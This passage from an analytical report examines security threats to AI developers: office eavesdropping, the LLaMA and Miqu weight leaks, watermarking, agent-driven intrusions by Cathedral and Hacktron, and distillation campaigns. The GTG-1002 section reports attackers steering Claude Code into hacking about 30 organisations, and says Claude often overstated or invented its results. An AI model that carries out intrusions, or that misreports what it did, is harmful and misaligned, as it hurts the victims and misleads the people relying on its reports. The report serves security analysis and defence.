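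Both descriptions could be accurate, because free software can provide encryption, live listening and speech-triggered recording on cheap hardware. OpenAI also has a reason to prefer the word "sophisticated", because the company looks less careless if the device in its executives' meeting room was hard to detect.

The cheap version should worry developers more. If $14 and a chatbot are enough, thousands of employees have the means to try, and the risk of getting caught is almost the only downside. Few would risk prison and a lucrative career, but a company can no longer assume that only a well-equipped opponent could bug its offices.

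### Why executives' conversations are worth stealing

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But according to the complaint, meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans, unreleased capabilities, commercial relationships and dealings with governments. A rival could learn the company's business plans and which research directions it had abandoned, and so avoid the same expensive mistakes.

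The defences that protect weights do little to protect speech. Because the weights are a large file, a company can protect them by limiting how fast data leaves its network and investigating large transfers. A recorder with a memory card does not have to send anything over the network. Uncompressed audio good enough for speech takes about 115 megabytes an hour (16,000 samples a second at two bytes each), so a 32-gigabyte card would hold roughly 280 hours, or seven 40-hour weeks.

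A hidden recorder also gets around the practice of sharing secrets only with people who need them. Alfozan had no right to attend the meetings, but the recorder would have given him the same information as the people in the room. A developer can require two people to approve access to a set of weights, but it can't place a similar control on what its executives say aloud.

Leavy argues that overhearing one boardroom discussion at a leading developer could spare a competitor years of work and billions in spending. This is probably an exaggeration. Buck Shlegeris guessed that working inside a lab is worth about two and a half months of foresight, and an eavesdropper would learn less than an employee who can ask questions and read the code. Executives also tend to discuss decisions and results rather than the technical details needed to reproduce them. Eavesdropping is likely to be most useful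 for learning commercial secrets, which lose their value once the company announces its plans. Staff found the OpenAI recorder after only about two days.

### Vetting, training and foreign researchers

The arrest drew attention to how AI companies protect themselves from their own staff. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on these measures, but it gets Alfozan's name and age wrong, so its details deserve some caution. Leading labs warn staff about romantic approaches by spies, tell them to use privacy screens on public transport, and have them wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. OpenAI's briefings include past cases in which Russian operatives sent women with champagne, and later other agents, to American diplomats' hotel rooms. Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to core datasets. Since 2018 Google has used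 an AI system called Facade to look for suspicious patterns in employees' activity and document access.

Such training helps honest employees recognise an approach but does little against someone who has already decided to steal. Monitoring should work better against that person. But Google was already using Facade when Ding began copying files in 2022, and the company discovered his main theft only after learning of his appearance in Beijing.

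Stricter vetting is the more contentious proposal. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that AI companies handle technology vital to defence without the security and oversight expected of defence contractors, and that some of them may not want that oversight. The stakes are comparable, but defence contractors rely on security clearances, which the US government generally grants only to citizens. AI companies could not easily adopt that rule. Six of the eight Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017, the design behind today's language models, came from outside the United States.

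Supporters of closer scrutiny can point out that governments have more power over their own citizens, particularly those with relatives still in the country. Saudi Arabia has also recruited inside a technology company before. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. But Abouammo was a US citizen, so a rule against Saudi nationals would not have covered him.

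A rule based on nationality would also catch many innocent people. Suppose a developer has 2,000 foreign employees, two of whom work for a foreign state. A vetting process that flags 80% of spies and only 5% of everyone else would flag one or two spies and about 100 innocent people. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever spies are rare. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 60 honest employees for each spy removed. Even investigating them would show foreign staff that their employer distrusts them, which would make an offer from their home country more attractive.

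Officials have already encouraged suspicion based on nationality in this case. The Justice Department's headline on the arrest begins "Saudi National", and Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications, although the charge has nothing to do with nationality. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to Leavy, but a label such as "Chinese national" would apply to far more people in the industry. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin.

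Vetting Alfozan before hiring him might have revealed some of his connections. His LinkedIn profile listed him as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, a Saudi investment firm, and the alleged contact with the royal may have begun before he joined OpenAI. Neither would have justified rejecting him, since investing and hearing about jobs are normal in the industry. Vetting employees also doesn't screen business partners, such as the chip buyer Megaspeed, which faces intelligence allegations of its own.

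The allegations instead suggest cheaper precautions that apply to everyone. OpenAI could have put a camera in the executive conference room before September, restricted entry to people with meetings there, and disabled or covered the television's USB ports. It could also have looked into why an engineer kept appearing near a room he had no authority to use. These checks depend on what a person does, so they should raise fewer false alarms than checks based on nationality, and they also work against citizens.

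### The FBI's capacity

Companies can watch and dismiss employees, but they depend on the government to search homes, trace payments and learn what foreign intelligence services are planning. FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Yet the FBI reportedly has counterintelligence vacancies, which it denies.

The FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after the recorder came to light, but the quick arrest does not settle that disagreement, because OpenAI had found the device and identified a suspect itself. Any shortage of agents would matter more in a case where the company had noticed nothing and the government had to give the first warning.

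## Leaks by people with authorised access: LLaMA and Miqu

A developer that gives its weights to outsiders depends on every one of them to keep the file private. In March 2023 someone published LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online under the name Miqu, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers. Both models are now obsolete, but developers still share unreleased models with testers and selected customers, so they still face this risk.

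### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights (*Introducing LLaMA*). Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests, though GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. The largest version was competitive with Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, but scored 63% against PaLM's 69% on a broad exam of academic and professional subjects.

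Touvron and colleagues estimated that training the largest version took 2,048 Nvidia chips about 21 days, or roughly a million chip-hours. At rental prices of a few dollars per chip-hour, the run would have cost a few million dollars, a small fraction of what a leading model costs today. The team had used only publicly available data and had described its methods in detail, so the weights were the main thing Meta was still restricting.

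Meta promised to decide case by case who could have access to LLaMA. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply, and the licence allowed only noncommercial research. The checks may have been light. The Decoder noted numerous Reddit comments that Meta had granted access without much questioning, though these are anecdotal.

A link to the files then appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, while Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to the evening before. The link was to a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. At two bytes per weight, the largest version is about 130 gigabytes and would take about three hours to download on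 a 100-megabit connection. Someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, to "save bandwidth".

Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who compared the leaked files with the official ones, told The Verge that they matched. Most people lacked the hardware to run the largest version, but users quickly got the smallest running on a single gaming graphics card, and on an ordinary processor at several words a second.

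Meta would not discuss the leak's source. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which leaves open whether the leaker was a genuine researcher or someone who had gained access dishonestly. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that the company defended its release strategy while sending takedown requests that cited copyright infringement. One GitHub user's copy went offline, but the torrent kept working.

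In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have known the model would spread (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers and offering access through an API. The spread was predictable, because if each of 500 recipients had only a 1% chance of leaking the file, at least one leak would be almost certain. But the senators acknowledged that researchers can do things with a full copy that they cannot easily do through an API.

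The letter was less convincing about the harm done. The senators showed that LLaMA would write a message for a scammer impersonating someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do, but their examples of actual use were mild, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so it evidently did not consider public weights a disaster.

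### Miqu

Mistral used Llama 2 to build the next model that leaked, which had 70 billion weights. According to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it around 28 January 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model expected prompts in Mistral's format and guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

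Quantising a model means storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware with some loss of precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits. Another user soon posted a version converted back to the longer format, although the conversion could not restore the lost precision.

Miqu was a stronger model for its time than Mistral suggested by calling it "old". The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best downloadable model. On one benchmark, only GPT-4, then the leading model, did better. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, and a single benchmark is weak evidence that Miqu was close to GPT-4 in general.

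Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained the leak in a post dated 31 January, which TechBriefly (2024) reproduces. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". The company had trained it quickly so that it could start working with a few selected customers, and had finished the main training in September 2023. Mensch did not name the employee or the customer, and he published neither evidence for his account nor the terms on which customers had received the model.

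He left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask the site to remove the files. This was sensible, because the model was four months old and the company was already replacing it. The leak also brought Mistral favourable publicity by showing how good even its older work was.

A takedown would have achieved little anyway. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting sites can make a model harder for casual users to find, but cannot delete copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can't force those people to install a safer version either. If a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can correct it for everyone at once or switch it off.

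The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are a poor guide to how easily a closed developer's best model would leak, because Meta and Mistral both favoured sharing their models widely and neither was protecting its most valuable secret. A company that expects to earn billions from a model has far more reason to limit who receives the file.

### Tracing a leak through marked copies

Mensch called the leaked copy of Miqu "watermarked". A developer can use watermarks to find out whose copy has leaked. Suppose it supplies a model to 1,000 customers and gives each a different number. Ten binary digits are enough, because they allow 1,024 combinations. The developer uses a secret key to select ten groups of weights, one for each digit. In each customer's copy, it raises the weights in a group slightly for a 1 or lowers them slightly for a 0. The changes are too small to affect the model's answers noticeably. If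 a copy later appears online, the developer compares it with the original, reads off the ten digits and looks up the customer.

Another method is to train each copy to give a distinctive reply to a secret prompt. The developer can then test a suspicious model through its public interface, without access to the model file.

A leaker can try to destroy the mark by quantising the model, which rounds off the weights and may erase small changes, or by training it further, which alters the weights again. Two customers can also compare their copies and alter the weights that differ. Bengio and colleagues describe designing marks that survive such modifications as an unsolved problem.

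Mensch did not say whether each customer's copy of Miqu had a different mark. If every copy had the same mark, it would have shown only that the model was Mistral's. Within about three days he blamed an employee of a particular customer, which suggests that Mistral had evidence identifying that customer, but the evidence may have been a confession or an account name rather than the mark.

The evidence for a mark in LLaMA is weaker. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the leaker had carelessly left in a unique identifier that Meta had put in the files to catch leakers. Meta has not confirmed this. Di Ferrante's comparison also counts against a personal mark in the weights, at least if the match was exact, because such a mark would have made two recipients' copies differ. An identifier could still have been in an accompanying file.

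Marks deter leaks by increasing the leaker's risk of punishment. Someone who posts a model out of enthusiasm gains little beyond strangers' admiration, so even a modest chance of dismissal or a lawsuit should outweigh the benefit. The threat works only if recipients know about it and believe that the developer would act. Marks also cannot recall a file that has already spread.

Marking copies is much weaker against espionage. A spy who passes a model to a government that keeps it secret runs little risk from a mark, because the developer never gets to examine the copy. A mark also identifies only the copy, so if fifty employees of a customer share one, investigators need the customer's access records to narrow the search. If a hacker stole the copy, the mark identifies the customer, who was the victim of the theft.

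### Leaks and intrusions

Unlike an intruder, someone who leaks a model received it with permission but breaks the conditions attached to it. Linwei Ding's conviction shows that a person with authorised access can still be guilty of theft in the legal sense. But the offence requires an intended economic benefit, which would be harder to prove against someone who gave a model away to everyone.

Leaks also require different defences from break-ins. Fixing software flaws keeps intruders out but does not stop a customer from copying a file that the developer has sent. To guard against leaks, a developer can reduce the number of recipients, mark their copies, or let them use the model without giving them the weights. Gekker and colleagues discuss hardware that would physically enforce custody of the weights. Such hardware might let customers run a model on their own premises without being able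 to copy it.

Giving people access to a model without giving them its weights makes a mistake easier to reverse. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems (Fortune, 2026). The company had limited the model to about 40 organisations, but David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, said that thousands of their employees probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". There was no report that anyone had copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore stop the unauthorised use by closing that route, whereas Meta could not stop people from using LLaMA once it was on their own computers.

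### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. For frontier developers, this still appears to be true in December 2026. The known incidents in 2026 involved training data, use of a model without permission, or internal business information.

Such silence is weak evidence of safety, partly because copying a file leaves the original in place. The owner has to notice the copying itself, usually from records of who opened the file or how much data left the network. Google had such records but did not discover Ding's first uploads for more than 19 months.

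A company that notices a breach may keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion into its internal messaging system but did not tell the public, which learned of it from the New York Times in 2024, more than a year later (ITPro, *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*).

How much reassurance silence should give depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let *t* be the probability, before considering the public record, that a theft has occurred, and *q* the probability that a theft would by now have become publicly confirmed. If nobody has confirmed one, the probability that a theft has nevertheless occurred is

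*t* × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *t* × *q*).

Suppose *t* is 20%. If nine in ten thefts would become public, silence reduces the probability to about 2%. If only one in ten would, silence reduces it to 18%. Both values of *q* are invented, but the lower one seems more realistic for a careful state that wants a model for its own use. The public found out about LLaMA and Miqu within days because the people who leaked them wanted others to have them.

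A thief who sold access to a stolen model would be easier to catch than one who used it privately. Researchers are developing methods to tell whether one model derives from another, and customers might recognise the way it responds, as users did when they connected Miqu with Mistral. The lack of public reports of stolen frontier models is therefore better evidence that nobody is openly selling one than that no government has one.

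## The Cathedral intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, an American security start-up, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents, AI models that work through long tasks with little supervision, ran software tools against the systems and got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Anthropic confirms the intrusion but disputes how serious it was and whether Cathedral followed the rules for outside testers. It has not accused Cathedral of theft.

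### What the agents reached

The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and published the story on 26 October. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which retells the Post's account, the agents exploited flaws in commercial products for administrative and sales work. They reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and staff Slack conversations about advanced AI models.

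Anthropic says the researchers entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic says the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. None of the claims reported from Cathedral's draft contradicts that.

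*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws. Cathedral says it warned the suppliers and is withholding their names for security reasons. Anthropic switched off the affected products until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed them. It also briefed federal officials, and says it has no evidence that anyone else used the same flaws.

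### Twelve hours or several days

Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* that Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, replied that the intrusion had taken "several days". Both this and the twelve-hour figure may be right. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software, failed, and then turned to the suppliers' products. The agents that succeeded could have run for twelve hours, while the whole project took several days. It is good news for Anthropic that its own software withstood the attack, but needing a week instead of twelve hours would not deter a thief.

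Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Google, by contrast, took more than 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads. However, "some" implies that other activity went unnoticed, and salary lists and messages are small enough to copy in minutes.

The Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition, to read the draft report. He said that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him, in Spanish, as saying that connecting other companies' applications to internal systems was already a "huge problem for everyone". His view deserves some weight because he had read the draft and had no part in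 the test, although Cognition and Anthropic both sell coding tools.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a more alarmed reaction from an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration, who feared that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. That description understates the resources and expertise of Cathedral, which has raised $160 million and whose chief executive, Gavin Kliger, was the Pentagon's chief data officer until April. The official also compared Anthropic's technology to nuclear weapons material, but the comparison best fits the model weights, which Cathedral did not reach. The inference about China is still reasonable, since its state hackers have more people and more time than a start-up.

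Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts of the intrusion. Cathedral sells security to companies and the US government, so a famous victim is good advertising. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Kliger was also involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was weeks away from listing its shares. Its confirmation that outsiders got in is the most reliable part of the story, because the company gained nothing by admitting it.

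### The rules for outside testers

Cathedral carried out the test under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws in the company's systems and pays them for what they report. The rules define which systems are "in scope" for attack and what testers must disclose. Anthropic says Cathedral broke these rules in two ways.

The first complaint is that the attack relied on several flaws in other companies' products, which Graham called "unusual and out of scope". Anthropic has a good reason for this limit, because it can permit strangers to attack its own systems but not a supplier's, where a test might expose other customers' data. But real attackers ignore such limits, and a programme that excludes suppliers may leave the easiest route unexamined. A developer could solve this by writing permission for such tests into its contracts with suppliers, though a large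 supplier might refuse.

Anthropic also complains that Cathedral did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it accessed the absolute minimum of data, as good practice requires. This does not answer the complaint, since a tester can access very little data and still leave steps out of the report. Omissions would matter because the victim has to account for every trace of an intrusion. If Anthropic finds an unexplained login from that week, it needs to know whether Cathedral or someone else was responsible. Neither side has published the records that would show whether Cathedral's disclosure was complete.

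OpenAI evidently did not hold the dispute against Cathedral. On 2 November it announced that Cathedral's researchers would work alongside its own staff, using OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences, and that it was more than quadrupling its bounties for critical findings. Wright notes that OpenAI had already raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, and that the announcement may have been referring to the same increase. Either sum is small compared with what a state might pay for a way into a frontier developer, so bounties mostly attract people who prefer to earn money legally.

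### How a supplier opens the door

Business software is useful because it connects to other systems. A tool that writes up meetings needs access to calendars and calls, and a sales tool needs customer records and often email. An employee or administrator grants this access through a digital key, which the supplier stores. An intruder who steals the key from the supplier can then read whatever the tool could read. Because the key is valid and belongs to a familiar product, the intrusion looks like normal activity on the developer's systems.

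The software company Vercel suffered an attack of this kind in April 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that intruders reached Vercel's internal systems by compromising Context.ai, an outside tool used by a Vercel employee. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* adds that the hacker got in through that employee's account. Hackers later claimed to have stolen Vercel customers' credentials and offered the data for sale. Other companies build their software on Vercel's platform, so any stolen credentials could have given attackers access to companies with no connection to Context.ai.

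Every tool connected to a developer's systems adds to the risk of exposure. If 100 tools each had an independent 1% chance a year of exposing those systems, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63%. A company can lower the risk by limiting what each tool may read, but it also has to know which tools its staff have connected. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) warns that employees now create their own AI agents, often at home, and unwittingly connect them to their employers' systems.

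Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software and argued that such dangerous technology should not begin in a private company's Slack. The Cathedral episode supports part of this criticism. But a developer that wrote its own messaging, payroll and sales software would have to find and fix all the flaws itself, which a large supplier may do better. Keeping technical discussions out of general business tools would be cheaper than replacing the tools.

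A supplier can also lose a developer's secrets to thieves who never enter the developer's systems, because the supplier holds some of those secrets itself. When training data was stolen from Mercor, the defences of its AI company customers were irrelevant. Training tasks and model answers show what a developer is currently trying to teach its models, and a thief who steals from a supplier that serves several developers can compare their plans. The reported unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems would be a third type of failure.

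### What a later attacker could do with business records

Isolating the computers that hold the weights, as RAND's security levels require, limits the damage from a break-in like Cathedral's, but access to the business systems can still help a spy who wants to steal the weights later.

Someone has to approve access to those isolated computers, repair them and move files in and out. Internal messages can reveal who does this, what the systems are called and how staff normally ask for access. An attacker who knows these details can write a convincing request in a colleague's name. Salary records and job offers help an intelligence service choose whom to approach, such as an engineer paid less than the rest of the team. An attacker can also use a list of business contacts to deceive customers, since a customer is more likely to open a message that names its real account manager.

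IT and personnel systems can be more directly useful to an intruder. Many companies create and cancel staff accounts automatically from personnel records, so an intruder who could alter those records might be able to create an account for a fake employee. There is no report that Cathedral could alter anything, and a well-run developer would require further checks before giving such an account access to the model weights.

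Messages can also contain algorithmic insights, and Cathedral says it reached Slack conversations about advanced models. Graham's assurance that the "most sensitive systems, like model weights and Claude conversations" were unaffected does not cover this kind of loss, which could matter to a competitor. Neither side has said which conversations the agents could open, so it is unclear how much it mattered here.

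The intruder who breached OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 also got technical details but did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models, the New York Times reported. Executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI. Anthropic was more open with the government in 2026, although Cathedral had already written a report and was unlikely to keep quiet.

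Fortune (2026) was the first to report that Anthropic was developing Mythos, which it learned from details the company had left in a database that anyone could open. A competitor could have learned of the model the same way, without a break-in.

Three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, went deeper into a developer's technical secrets than Cathedral is known to have gone. On 25 July 2026 they combined two critical flaws to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, according to the firm's account in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) cites Hacktron's claim that it also reached OpenAI's internal code repository before reporting the flaws. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude and needed "less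 than 72 hours", according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. Like Cathedral, they were working within a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026).

### Cheaper attacks and the GTG-1002 campaign

Breaking into a company used to require skilled people to survey its systems, find a flaw, write code to exploit it, test stolen passwords and sort through the files. AI agents can now do much of this work on many targets at once.

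In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002. It believed that the Chinese government backed the attackers. They had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to infiltrate about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attempts succeeded "in a small number of cases", The Information reported. Anthropic believed it was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

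Outside researchers doubted this. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than legitimate users did. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Critics also complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let others check its findings. Anthropic conceded in its report that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful and its own monitoring as effective.

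These objections to the 2025 evidence were fair, but later events have undermined the scepticism about what agents can do. Cathedral and Hacktron have since used agents against two of the best-funded targets in the industry, and Anthropic has confirmed that Cathedral's attack worked. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during its own tests. Yildirim cites a Reuters report on a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents, running on Claude Code and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, targeted more than 1,200 business websites over several weeks and broke into more than 100. A success rate of roughly 8% might not be worthwhile for a team of human experts, but it can be profitable when each failed attempt uses only some computing.

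Britain's AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge, in some of its tests of AI hacking, and Axios notes that not every attacker could afford this. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that many would cost $1,000. A day of expert supervision at $100 an hour would add $800, so one attempt by AI agents would cost $1,800. Three experts working for two weeks at the same rate would cost $24,000. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, the proceeds must exceed $480,000 to cover the cost of the human team, but only $36,000 to cover the cost of the agents.

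These prices are illustrative, and Grieco of Cisco, which has tested such models, told Axios that the models work best when experienced attackers use them with good supporting software. Even so, a tenfold fall in cost would change which companies are worth attacking. A state was always willing to spend $24,000 on a chance of reaching a frontier developer directly. Dozens of small suppliers, such as a company that makes the developer's scheduling software, may have been safe mainly because nobody would spend expert time on them.

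Defenders can use the same agents, as OpenAI plans to do with Cathedral, but the flaws they find must still be fixed. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic has given selected companies and researchers access to Mythos to search widely used software for flaws. Early in the project, Risky Bulletin reported that people had confirmed more than 1,500 of the critical flaws the model found, and that almost 100 had been patched. A developer can repair its own software as soon as it learns of a flaw, but with a supplier's product it must wait for a fix or, as Anthropic did in October, switch the product off.

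## Copying models through their outputs: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

A company that distills a rival's model can acquire some of its abilities as a customer, without breaking into anything. American developers and security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale since late 2024, often through fake accounts. There is good evidence that such campaigns took place, but it is far less certain how much the companies gained or whether US law treats the practice as theft.

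### How distillation works

Toner traces distillation to a 2015 paper by Google researchers, who developed it for image and speech recognition. They wanted a small, cheap model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). Google still distills its fast Gemini Flash models from its own larger ones.

To distill a language model, a developer chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as 50,000 programming problems. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, perhaps running each program and discarding those that fail. It then adjusts the student's weights until the student is likely to write similar answers.

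This last step depends on how much of the teacher's output the developer can see. A language model writes one word fragment, or token, at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer that runs the teacher on its own machines can read all these probabilities. Let *c*ₜ be the prompt plus the answer up to position *t*, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the next token. Training then minimises

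−Σₜ Σᵥ *p*(*v* | *c*ₜ) × log *q*(*v* | *c*ₜ),

where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. The total is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

A paying customer usually receives only the text. The customer knows that the teacher wrote the token *y*ₜ, but not how probable the alternatives were, so training minimises

−Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ).

This is ordinary training on text written by a model. If the teacher gives "but" a probability of 70%, "yet" 20% and "though" 10%, then with the first formula the student learns all three probabilities at once. With the second, the student sees only one word per answer and needs many answers to learn the proportions. Averaged over enough answers, the two formulas are equivalent. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes copying slower and more expensive but does not prevent it.

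Officials and companies now use "distillation" to mean more than imitation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses of a stronger model: producing new training examples, writing out reasoning for the student to copy, removing errors from existing data, and grading the student's own attempts. In the last case, the student tries a problem, the teacher scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring approaches more likely. The student never sees the teacher's answer, so neither formula applies. A good grader is especially valuable for work that is hard to check automatically, such as translating a large program into another programming language.

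The student picks up the skills the prompts covered, along with some of the teacher's style and mistakes. Written reasoning is the most useful material because it contains the method as well as the answer. The distiller does not get the teacher's weights, design or training recipe, and learns little about skills the prompts left out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that the result depends partly on how many answers the distiller collects and how much computing power it has for training.

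Anthropic warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that a model trained on another model's outputs is unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as weapons development. This is plausible, since someone who asks for thousands of computer programs collects very few refusals. But the new model's developer can train in whatever restrictions it wants. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid subjects that China censors.

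### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and said the companies had broken both that restriction and its terms of service.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the company |
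|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | The same kind of data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

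The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which is not suspicious in itself. A programmer whose AI agent makes dozens of requests per task could reach that number within weeks. But usage varied widely between the companies. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. MiniMax produced about four-fifths of the total traffic, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, produced less than 1%.

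Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because many accounts sent near-identical prompts about a narrow skill, with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Outsiders cannot check these identifications, because Anthropic has not published the underlying data. The company also favours strict export controls on chips. Others cite Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, but Anthropic argues that distillation explains that progress. Its claims are specific, however, and other companies reported similar behaviour. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs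 and found ways around its access restrictions. Google described attempts to distil Gemini but did not name the companies responsible.

Some of the 16 million exchanges may have had nothing to do with training. US security agencies later said that MiniMax's staff also used Claude Code for their own software work, which breaks the access rules but doesn't copy anything into a model. Most of MiniMax's traffic concerned coding, so its 13 million exchanges could include a good deal of everyday programming. The total could also be too low, because Anthropic could count only the campaigns it had noticed.

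Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune its reasoning model, R1. A third of Lambert's total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times as many, though CNAS says that even a third would be larger by "orders of magnitude". DeepSeek's own share was much smaller than a third. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for R1's fine-tuning set.

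At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, collecting the answers in all three campaigns would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million, compared with hundreds of millions for a leading model's final training run. The companies would also have had to pay for training on the answers and for their failed attempts.

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators in June. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, few enough for each account to pass as an ordinary customer. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

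### The grey market in access

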